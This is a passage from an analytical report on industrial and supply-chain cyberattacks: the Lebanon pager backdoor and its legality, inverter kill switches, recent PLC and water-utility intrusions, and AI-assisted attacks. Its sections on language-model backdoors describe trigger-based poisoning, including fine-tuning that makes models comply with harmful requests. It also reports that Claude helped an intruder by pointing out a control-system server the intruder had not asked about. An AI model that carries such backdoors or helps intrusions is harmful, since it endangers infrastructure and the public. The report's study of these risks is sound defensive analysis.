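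These accounts are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026) later reported that investigators had found evidence of access to a supertanker's propulsion system. Such access would be serious, but an intruder can reach a system without changing anything in it. If someone did alter the engine speed, the Coast Guard's statement is hard to explain, unless it referred only to the ship's condition at the time.

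The evidence about other ships is weaker. Bloomberg's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) describes a gas tanker whose crew reported a systems failure as a suspected attack, but such failures can also happen without one. Officials are still investigating whether Iran was involved in the wider series. In NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026), researchers at the industrial security company Dragos said they had no evidence linking the ship and refrigeration attacks to each other or to that summer's attacks on water systems.

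A shared firewall gives an attacker a way into many ships, but no single command would damage them all, because their engines, steering and cargo systems differ and crews can often take manual control. An attacker would probably have to study each type of ship separately, whereas the supermarket attackers could use much the same defrost settings in many shops.

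## Tampering through suppliers of hardware, software and AI models

The intruders on the ships' networks used flaws that the firewall's manufacturer had left in by accident. A supplier can also build in a weakness deliberately, or unknowingly pass on one that somebody else has planted. Customers then install it themselves, inside their own defences. An attacker who corrupts one product can reach every plant or household that buys it, including some that would be very hard to break into directly. However, the attacker usually cannot choose the buyers, and every copy sold gives someone another chance to notice the tampering.

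Weaponising supply chains can also refer to governments restricting exports, for example of advanced chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Weaponisation of Critical Technologies* uses the phrase only for tampering and the exploitation of hidden weaknesses, and mentions export controls separately. A company that cannot buy a chip knows at once and can look for another supplier, but a company that has a tampered chip may not find out until the chip misbehaves. The defences also differ, since stockpiling protects a buyer from an export ban but not from a backdoor already in the product.

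### The pagers in Lebanon

In early 2024 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, switched from mobile phones to pagers because Israel was listening to its calls. It ordered 5,000 from a seller that appeared to be an ordinary electronics business. Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, had designed the pagers and hidden explosives in their batteries.

Dawn's *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters investigation, describes the pagers' battery. A thin sheet holding six grams of plastic explosive lay between two battery cells, beside a strip of flammable material that served as the detonator. Neither contained metal. When the pagers arrived in February, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious.

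The battery and the pager were both new products, and a careful buyer might have wondered why nobody had heard of them, so the agents invented a history. They obtained a licence to use the name of Gold Apollo, a well-known Taiwanese brand, and Gold Apollo's website displayed the pager. Its chairman said that he knew nothing about the explosives and that his company was a victim. Somebody also set up online battery shops and praised the battery in hobbyist forums. According to The Media Line's *Paging Hezbollah* (2026), the sellers quoted ordinary customers high prices and offered Hezbollah a much lower one, so that Hezbollah would be the buyer.

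On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria, most of them after beeping as if a message had arrived. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Reuters reported a total of 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded. UN human rights experts (OHCHR, 2024) counted about 500 people with severe eye injuries. The Media Line describes all the dead and injured in the pager explosions as members of Hezbollah, but the UN experts reported that a boy, a girl and medical staff were among those killed over the two days, and Amnesty International (2024) counted at least four civilians among the dead. It is still unclear how many of the wounded were civilians.

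In November 2024, the office of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that he had told his cabinet he approved the pager attack on Hezbollah, according to DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024).

The pagers had a hardware backdoor, with a radio message as the trigger and an explosion as the hidden behaviour. The attack used no adversarial algorithm, and the pagers contained no machine learning. The hard parts were making a battery that passed inspection and getting one particular customer to buy the pagers.

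### Whether the attack was lawful

Israel is a party to Amended Protocol II, a treaty on mines and booby-traps. Article 7(2) prohibits booby-traps "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are specifically designed and constructed to contain explosives, even when the target is a soldier. Just Security's *Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II on Conventional Weapons* finds a strong basis for concluding that Israel violated this ban, because the batteries were purpose-built and mass-produced. The Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law*, by retired British air commodore William Boothby, reached a similar view from early reports. Boothby also thought that such a weapon could in principle comply with the separate rule against indiscriminate weapons.

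In the Lieber Institute's *Well, it Depends* (2024), the law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany doubt that the ban applies. Some pagers exploded in their owners' pockets, and Cohen and Shany question whether a device that someone else sets off remotely is a booby-trap. Just Security answers that the treaty requires only that the device functions unexpectedly *when* the victim does something apparently safe, such as carrying a pager.

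Cohen and Shany also argue that the ban covers only objects with no military use, and that Hezbollah bought these pagers for military communication. They point to an early draft that explicitly exempted military equipment. But the final text of Article 7(2) has no such exemption, so the draft could equally mean that the negotiators considered one and dropped it.

A separate dispute is about who held the pagers. In *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security*, a speech to the Security Council, UN human rights chief Türk argued that nobody can weigh the harm to civilians without knowing who has each device or who is nearby. Cohen and Shany reply that Hezbollah probably gave most of the pagers to fighters, and that the small charges mainly hurt whoever held them. On that assumption, they consider the attack proportionate even if 5 to 10 per cent of the holders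 were civilians, which would be 250 to 500 people for 5,000 pagers. They compare this percentage to the share of missiles that miss. The comparison is a little generous to the attack, because someone who fires a missile can usually look at the target first.

The argument under Article 7(2) seems stronger than the proportionality argument because it depends mostly on how Israel made the pagers, which is fairly well documented. The proportionality argument depends on what Israeli officials knew about the pagers' holders, which they have not published.

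### Signed updates and service access

Few suppliers would hide explosives in a product, but many can change what it does after they have sold it. Suppose the manufacturer of the tank's PLC writes new software to correct a fault. It calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a private key that only the manufacturer should have. The PLC holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If anyone alters the file on the way, the fingerprint no longer matches and the PLC rejects the update.

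A signature on an update, like one on a design file for a 3D printer, does not rule out tampering before signing. An attacker can also steal the private key, and a manufacturer can add malicious code itself, on its own initiative or on a government's orders. The PLC would accept the update in every case. Tampering before signing has already happened with office software. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the American company SolarWinds installed a properly signed update to which intruders had added a backdoor. The intruders went further into about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies, far fewer than the backdoor allowed them to reach.

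An attacker who controls the manufacturer's remote service may not need an update, because the ordinary commands technicians use to change settings or switch a device off may be enough.

### Solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters in Europe come from China, and most are connected to the internet, so they have become the main test case for how far governments should trust a foreign supplier.

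The evidence of suspicious parts comes from a May 2025 Reuters report, reprinted in The Watch, a magazine for military and security professionals. Two unnamed people said that American experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. One said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Neither source named a manufacturer or gave a number. The US Department of Energy replied that such a function "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers needed to know about it. Huawei, the largest manufacturer of inverters, declined to comment. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025).

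That criticism is fair. A radio left out of a manual could be a sign of sabotage, or the manufacturer might have bought a standard circuit board that happened to include one. To tell the difference, an outside engineer would need to know which radio it was, whether it had power and what the software did with it.

Manufacturers' capabilities are much better established. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) quotes Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council as saying that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", normally for safety or to stabilise the grid. It also reports that there is no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

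The hidden radios would matter mainly at large solar farms, where utilities typically use firewalls to stop inverters from contacting China directly. Home inverters usually connect to their manufacturers' servers anyway.

Governments fear that someone could switch off many inverters at once. Experts in the Reuters report thought that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could disrupt supplies widely in Europe, while Podewils puts the figure at roughly 10. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough reserve to survive suddenly losing 3 gigawatts, so the lower estimate is only just beyond what engineers plan for. Chinese manufacturers have supplied inverters for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity, and 10 gigawatts is less than 5 per cent of that.

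These comparisons are based on maximum output, which solar panels approach only around midday in good weather. At night, switching off a solar farm's inverters would remove no solar power. Podewils also represents European manufacturers, who would gain from a ban, and other warnings in the Reuters report came from a competing inverter company. They may still be right about the danger, but someone without a commercial interest needs to check their figures.

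#### The European restrictions

In April 2026, the European Commission restricted the use of EU money for projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers. The International Energy Agency lists the high-risk countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major supplier. A Commission spokesperson told pv magazine (*EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*, 2026) that grid-connected projects already in preparation could be exempt if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted them for decision before 1 November. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) reports that the restrictions start in April 2027 for installations not connected to the grid, and that the United States has followed with similar restrictions.

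China's Ministry of Commerce strongly criticised the European rules in May and warned of damage to trade. Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reports that investors and the renewable energy industry asked for a delay, which the Commission refused in September. However, *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft under which each company would be judged separately. This could be fairer to a manufacturer with good security, but the Commission would need evidence about particular companies, and no company is named in the published evidence.

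The restrictions slow the growth of the problem but do not reduce it, because inverters already on roofs can stay and member states can still buy Chinese ones with their own money. European inverters cost only about 2 per cent more, according to a Commission official, so the change may add little to the cost of new projects. But European inverters can also have kill switches, so buying them removes the risk that Beijing orders the manufacturer to use one, but not the risk that a criminal steals an administrator's password.

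### Connected vehicles

Vehicles with remote updates raise the same concern, and farm machines and trains have already been disabled. The farm machines were John Deere equipment that Russian troops took from a Ukrainian dealership in May 2022. The trains, in Poland, stood idle for months that summer during a dispute between their manufacturer, Newag, and a railway company. Policy Options blames digital locks that Newag used, but Newag denies putting deliberate faults in its software.

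In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested an electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong. It found that Yutong could reach the controls for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, and so could in theory stop the bus. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so. Yutong said that it obeyed local laws and used vehicle data for maintenance and improvement.

The United States has gone further with cars than the EU has with inverters. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans the sale of new passenger cars with certain communication or self-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. Unlike the European funding rules, the US rule applies to private buyers, although it also leaves existing cars on the road.

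### How a backdoor gets into an AI model

A plant that buys an AI model depends on its supplier in a further way, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its parameters, or weights, as an engineer can read a program. Whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor by giving the training process two goals:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j+t),\,y^{*}\big)$$

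Here θ is the weights, t is the trigger, y* is the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs, so the finished model performs well on them. An attacker who can only add training examples gets much the same result by adding ones that pair the trigger with the wrong answer.

An ordinary acceptance test measures only the first sum. Suppose the model inspects parts by camera, and the trigger is a mark that appears by chance in one picture in a million. A buyer who tests the model on 10,000 pictures has about a 1 per cent chance of including the mark, and would probably dismiss the resulting wrong answer as an ordinary error.

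*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), an article on military AI and the laws of war, describes how outsiders can gain access to the development of military AI. Developers download public datasets without checking them, pay outside workers to label pictures, and adapt existing models instead of training new ones. Even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones. If a fleet of machines runs on one base model, a single trigger could affect all of them.

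A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware, because files in some older formats can run code when a program opens them. Security companies have found malicious files of this kind on public model-sharing sites. A malware scanner can look for that code but cannot find a backdoor in the model's weights.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Large language models learn from so much text that poisoning them used to look impractical. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the attacker would have to write 260 million.

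*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the share of training text that is poisoned hardly matters to whether an attack works. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish.

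With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, roughly 600 times less than previously assumed necessary. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, so getting 250 documents onto the public web does not seem to be the main difficulty.

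The planted behaviour was mild, since an engineer would notice at once if an assistant produced gibberish. A saboteur would want a model that gives a plausible but wrong set point under particular conditions, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that so few documents could install a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a much larger frontier model.

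Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Earlier studies of this question produced conflicting results. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour.

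A more serious result came from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, this held when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning is also the step an industrial supplier is most likely to carry out itself, often with data from contractors. However, Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could plant examples in that data than on the public web.

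None of these models ran industrial equipment, and public evidence of a planted backdoor in a plant's model is lacking. The nearest result is the poisoned solar forecast that Chen, Xie and colleagues tested on simulated networks. Many industrial models are small and are trained on the plant's own records, so poisoned web pages would not reach them, although an intruder could poison the records. Poisoned web pages are a greater risk to an AI agent built on a general language model, but the attacker must still get the trigger into something the agent reads, perhaps a maintenance log.

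### What the checks can catch

Buyers have several ways to check what a supplier gives them, and each leaves a different gap.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Who made a part or supplied a dataset | A front company with convincing paperwork |
| Digital signature | That the file is the one the supplier signed | Anything harmful added before signing |
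| Component list | The parts the supplier declares | The parts it leaves out |
| Inspection | What is inside the unit examined | Later updates, and parts that look ordinary |
| Backdoor scan | Some triggers that change a model's output | Unusual triggers and subtle behaviour |

Provenance records would have helped Hezbollah little, because the pager carried a real brand under licence. Such records are more useful when a buyer traces them to their source, for example by visiting the factory. The Hong Kong company that advertised the battery was not at its stated address or listed in the city's company register.

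Component lists work better against carelessness than against deliberate tampering. The Department of Energy wants suppliers to provide a "software bill of materials", an inventory of the programs and libraries in a product. An owner can use it to quickly find which devices contain a newly discovered flaw. But a software list would not normally include hardware such as the suspicious radios, and a supplier that hides a radio could also leave it out of a hardware list, so someone still has to open the device to check.

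Inspection is probably the strongest check on hardware, if inspectors measure the right thing. The scanners missed the explosive, but it and its wrapping filled about a third of the battery pack, so the pack held much less energy than a normal one of the same weight. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries drained too quickly but kept handing out the pagers. Comparing the pack's weight with its measured capacity would have shown that something inside was not battery. Israel took the risk of closer inspection seriously. The Media Line, citing Israel's Channel 12, reports that Israel killed a Hezbollah member who planned to examine the pagers and bombed a shipment of Iranian X-ray equipment.

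Taking one pager apart carefully could have exposed the tampering in the whole order, because all the pagers had the same design. Taking apart an inverter is less conclusive, because the manufacturer can change its software the day after the inspection. Owners can test an update on a few devices before installing it on the rest, which would catch an update that fails immediately but not one set to activate on a certain date or on command.

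A signature on an AI model's weights shows that the buyer has the file the supplier released. It would not reveal 250 poisoned documents in the training data, which the supplier may not know about either. Filtering the data before training could remove the crude gibberish used in the experiments, but it would work less well against a method that Souly and colleagues cite, in which a model learns a response to a prompt that never appears in its training data.

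Many backdoor scanners search the finished model for a small input change that pushes the output towards one result, regardless of the rest of the input. This suits a model that sorts parts into good and bad from camera images. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible three-token triggers, so a scanner cannot try them all and has to use the model's internal calculations to guide the search. It also needs some criterion for bad behaviour. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a set point that is slightly too high is hard to tell from a normal one.

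## What attackers have done so far, and what AI added

Most attacks that reached industrial equipment in 2025 and 2026 began with devices that their owners had left open to the internet. When attackers used AI at all, they used it to explore a network or write code.

Such attacks are also rare compared with ordinary crime. Dragos' *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q2 2026* counts 1,140 ransomware attacks on industrial organisations between April and June, up from 1,020 in the previous three months. Manufacturers suffered 747 of the 1,140. Ransomware locks data until the victim pays. The criminals don't need to understand industrial equipment, because a factory that loses its office computers may stop production as a precaution.

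Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the same quarter. Only a few reached machinery, and the damaging ones differed from the others in that the attacker understood the process. The attack on the Israeli food plant's compressors was one of them.

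### The campaign against water systems

A group linked to Iran has disrupted PLCs in the United States since at least March 2026, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026). The victims included water utilities, energy companies and local governments. The attackers looked for badly configured PLCs exposed to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They then copied the control programs and altered or deleted parts of them.

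At one site, the altered program preserved the logic that later stages of the process relied on, but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. In the tank example, this would be like leaving the pump's normal routine in place but removing the rule that stops it in an emergency. Some changes disabled shutdowns and alarms, and the attackers also falsified the data on operators' screens. Stuxnet also combined a dangerous change with a false display, but its makers had to get into a plant that was not connected to the internet. In the American campaign, the agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in only a few cases.

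ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes how the group prepared, based on research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group rented more than 65 servers in Europe and installed genuine engineering software on them, so its connections looked like an engineer's normal work. Each month between March and June 2026, it added support for another make or type of industrial equipment to one of these servers. That server is also on the list of suspicious addresses that the American agencies published in July. This supports both accounts, although Unit 42 may have started from the agencies' list.

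#### Two waves in July

In July, attackers locked operators out of the control systems at many American water utilities, including several in Minnesota. Staff could not manage the equipment remotely, so they had to run it by hand. NPR reports that some towns, including Braham, switched to a backup supply or told residents to boil their water while they looked for the cause. There is no evidence that the attacks made the water dangerous.

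The number of known victims grew as the investigation continued. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) mentions more than 30 community water utilities. By late August, CISA had counted malicious activity against more than 100 water and wastewater systems, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026), which adds that the activity caused no significant disruption. Many of the PLCs were connected directly to mobile modems. In December, NPR mentioned hundreds of American facilities. These counts may not all measure the same thing, since attackers can target a system without getting control of it.

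NPR's December report also covered new research by Dragos, which had discovered a second wave of attacks in July. In November, Dragos was following the social media posts of the American Reckoning, a self-described activist group that released a large collection of material about the attacks. The researchers judged the material genuine and found evidence in it of malware they named TURNTAG.

In the second wave, the attackers used TURNTAG to change the settings of a different type of industrial device and push equipment towards its operating limits, rather than lock anyone out. They also tried to turn off alarms. The malware sent commands straight to devices on the open internet, so the attackers did not need a stolen password. Operators could notice the change only if they knew the previous settings and happened to check the current ones. Together, the two waves hit thousands of devices in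 more than two dozen countries, including some devices used in oil and gas and in manufacturing.

Dragos calls TURNTAG unsophisticated. Ryan Pearson, who manages the company's search for new threats, told NPR that "disrupting industrial equipment at scale now depends on exposure, not skill". Kaspersky's finding about process knowledge is consistent with this because it concerns a different outcome. An attacker who changes settings at random on thousands of devices will probably disrupt some of them, but destroying a particular compressor requires knowing which valve protects it. Pearson thinks the attackers understood little about the processes they were interfering with, which may be why NPR describes no explosion or wrecked machine.

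The public evidence that AI helped to write TURNTAG is thin. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026) repeats another outlet's report that Dragos considers this likely. NPR's account, which quotes Dragos directly, mentions AI only as a general trend. Even if AI did help, a competent programmer could probably have written such simple malware without it, so AI may mainly have saved time.

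#### Who was behind it

The American government has not formally blamed anyone for the July attacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* considers Iran the likely culprit because the attacks fit its past behaviour, such as a 2020 attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water. It also says Iranian groups publicise their attacks and sometimes exaggerate the effects.

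Past behaviour is weaker evidence of who carried out an attack when the method is this simple, because anyone who can find exposed devices can copy it. Dragos treats STRUVITE, its name for the group behind the second wave, as separate from CyberAv3ngers, which the American agencies connect to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Dragos found technical overlap between the two but no clear link, and it does not tie STRUVITE to any country. The agencies list Shahid Kaveh, the unit that France blames for the supermarket attacks, as another name for CyberAv3ngers.

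### Energy sites in Poland and Britain

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They got in through vulnerable equipment at the edge of the victims' networks and used wipers, programs that destroy data. At the wind and solar farms they also damaged remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between a site and its operator.

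The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power and the homes still had heating. Wiping a controller prevents the operator from monitoring or adjusting the equipment, but it doesn't necessarily stop the equipment, because a turbine can keep turning on its last settings.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* analyses two wipers, one of which reportedly shows signs that a language model helped write the code that overwrites files. Wiping files is one of the easier parts of such an operation. There is no sign that AI did the harder work of gaining access to dozens of sites and striking them on the same day.

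In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) reported that attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant that December. They used a private section of a mobile network that is supposed to carry only one customer's traffic. The investigators had not seen this route before and took more than three months to find it. This case and the modems on American water systems suggest that mobile connections deserve more attention than they usually get.

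Experts disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Dragos and another security company, ESET, had blamed a different group with moderate confidence.

Much less is known about the British case. The Sunday Telegraph reported that a cyberattack in July 2026 put a power plant out of action for four days, and it blamed hackers linked to Iran. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming the site or the attackers, and The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that nobody lost power. The Irish Times (2026) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. This fits the minister's statement if the generator was too small to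 be regulated.

The government has not said how the attackers got in, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether AI played a part. This also makes the four-day closure hard to interpret, because the attackers might have damaged equipment, or the owner might have kept a working plant closed while engineers checked it.

### A language model finds a control system

The clearest case of AI assistance is a failed attack on a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 files from the attack on the utility. Most are malicious scripts written by AI.

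The attacker was already inside the utility's business network and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the business network to the industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude then found that a single password protected the server, read the manufacturer's documentation and drew up lists of likely passwords. Two rounds of automated guessing failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen information and write reports in Spanish.

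Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, which came from public sources, but was struck by the speed. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept correcting it as parts failed. According to Dragos, work that would have taken days or weeks took hours. Its analysts based that comparison on their experience, since nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI.

The model's suggestion of a target may matter more than the speed it added. The attacker showed no knowledge of industrial systems and, judging by the files, no interest in them until the model pointed one out. Criminals often break into the business networks of industrial companies. If a model had made the same suggestion in 5 per cent of the ransomware cases that Dragos counted for one quarter, 57 intruders would have learned about a control system they might otherwise have ignored. Most would probably still want money, and some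 might threaten the water supply to get it.

The attempt failed because the model could not guess a password. A better model might find another way past it, but might also fail if the server accepted connections only from inside the control network.

### Scripts aimed at exposed controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of a second AI-assisted operation, this one against industrial controllers themselves. Their *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that can read and change the memory, settings and control programs of these widely used PLCs. The attackers look for devices that are open to the internet and have outdated software or default passwords, and they disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring programs.

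The activity that the agencies call "an active threat" is mostly preparation. They think the attackers are studying particular sites and testing their methods on different models of PLC so they can cause disruption later. Some of the scripts write data to the controllers, possibly as a test. In their warning, the agencies describe no resulting accident or stoppage, name no country and give no number of victims. The attackers most often target manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

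According to the agencies, AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to write working attack scripts. They do not explain how they identified the scripts as AI-generated, and they do not measure the time saved. The attackers build on free software that engineers use to communicate with these controllers, so much of the code they needed already existed. AI seems to have helped most with combining the parts and fixing errors, which is useful to someone who could not do that alone.

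The weaknesses are old. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) says that, at utilities, AI is adding to a problem experts have warned about for years. Taking a PLC off the internet removes the easiest way in, whether a person or an AI wrote the script.

### Malware with invented file names

ZionSiphon, malware meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants and raise the chlorine in the water to unsafe levels, shows how badly AI-written code can fail when its author does not know the target. The security company Darktrace published an analysis of it on 16 April 2026, and later news reports suggested that a small correction would make the malware work.

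Dragos' *ZionSiphon* rejects this. The malware looks for certain programs and folders on the infected computer to decide whether it has reached a desalination plant, and edits certain settings files to change the chlorine level. Dragos found that none of these exist in real plants and that they are probably a language model's guesses. The code for communicating with industrial devices was also unrealistic, and the code that spreads the malware and deletes it afterwards had errors. Dragos estimates that a working version would need months of research and probably a break-in at the intended plant to learn how it operates.

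DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* is more cautious about the role of AI. It says the code is consistent with help from a language model under human direction. It also suggests that the malware may be partly propaganda, because it contains political messages and cannot carry out its attack. Such a program could still work as propaganda if newspapers reported that Israel's water was in danger.

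Dragos has an unusually strict standard for industrial malware. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025) requires that it be able to affect industrial control systems, have a malicious purpose and cause adverse effects. ZionSiphon has only the malicious purpose. CyberScoop reported at the time that Dragos counted fewer than ten publicly known samples that could threaten such systems. TURNTAG later became the tenth.

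ZionSiphon and TURNTAG are both simple, but ZionSiphon needed correct details about the software inside a particular kind of plant, and whoever wrote it did not have them. TURNTAG only had to send valid commands to devices that would accept them from anyone. In Monterrey, Claude was already inside the network and could look up what it needed in the manufacturer's documentation. Once an attacker has access, a language model's lack of knowledge about a plant is therefore a weak defence, because the model can read the plant's own files.

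### Tests of what models can do

Recorded attacks are a poor guide to what the newest AI models could do, because investigators may take months to publish their findings. Controlled tests produce results sooner, but each leaves out part of a real attack.

Frenos, a company that sells security assessments for industrial networks, tested ten models and found that three of them built attack plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. Nobody carried the plans out. A plan can look convincing and still depend on a password that does not work or a connection that a firewall blocks. Suppose a plan has seven steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working. If any failure ends the attack, the plan succeeds about 21 per cent of the time. An AI agent that can see why a step failed and try something else will do better, as Claude did when it repaired its own program in Monterrey. Frenos also sells protection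 against the kind of attack it tested, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested how well seven AI models could attack simulated networks. One network represented an industrial site, where a complete attack took seven steps. The most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and the best attempt completed three. The newest model tested dates from February 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results are weak evidence of what models can do now.

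By September, AI's ability to help attackers had been tested on industrial hardware. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack PLCs that water utilities and other industries use. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, describes the situation as "not disastrous just yet".

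A flaw in a PLC gives an attacker control of the device. To cause an overflow, for example, the attacker must also know that this PLC runs the inlet pump, what level is dangerous and whether a float switch will cut the power. That information is often in engineering drawings and manuals, which language models are good at reading. The most useful test would give a model a working process, real documents and a functioning safety interlock, then measure whether anything was damaged. It would also include a person with the same access but no AI, because what AI adds can't be measured without that comparison.

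Tests and incidents currently give slightly different evidence about what AI adds to attacks. Before the August warning and the September tests, Dragos wrote that real attackers had not used AI that carries out industrial attacks on its own, and that existing models gave them no new industrial capabilities. The first claim still fits the public record, because people chose the targets or directed the work in the known cases. The second is less certain, because a model that helps to exploit a PLC gives an inexperienced attacker a new capability, even if an expert could already do it.

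### Has anyone attacked a plant's model?

All the evidence of AI so far concerns the attackers' tools, and none of these cases clearly involved an attack on a machine-learning model.

| Case | Effect on equipment | Attack on a learned model | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Some controllers damaged, power and heat continued | None reported | Suspected in one wiper |
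| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | None, the attempt failed | None reported | Extensive |
| American PLCs, from March 2026 | Safe limits overridden, alarms disabled | None reported | Not established |
| ZionSiphon, spring 2026 | None, the code did not work | None | Probable |
| Water systems, first wave, July 2026 | Operators locked out | None reported | Not established |
| TURNTAG, second wave, July 2026 | Settings changed | None reported | Likely, according to a second-hand report |
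| British generator, July 2026 | Offline for four days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scripts in the August 2026 warning | No damage described | None reported | Yes, in writing the scripts |

There appears to be no confirmed industrial attack that used adversarial machine learning, and public databases of AI incidents are not much help in finding one. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records the Monterrey case, in which the attacker used AI as a tool. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so it would miss an attack on a plant's AI model unless a journalist had described it as one.

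MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a more specialised catalogue, ATLAS, of attacks on AI systems. Many of its cases are demonstrations by researchers. In one well-known real case, a fraud in China, criminals animated faces from photographs they had bought and used them to get past a tax system's face recognition. They made money by fooling a learned model, but the model checked identities and did not control equipment.

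Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" that attackers who face a learned model use simple tricks, such as the cropped and blurred images in the paper's study of phishing pages, because they take little effort and often work. The groups behind the July attacks did not need even these tricks, since they could send commands directly to the equipment.

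The nearest thing to evasion in the industrial record is equally simple. The scripts in the August warning imitate monitoring software, and CyberAv3ngers connected with the programs that real engineers use. Both methods could get past a learned detector that monitors network traffic, because the traffic would look normal to it. But the attackers would probably have done the same to fool a human or a fixed rule, and there is no evidence that a learned detector was in use.

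#### Attacks that nobody noticed

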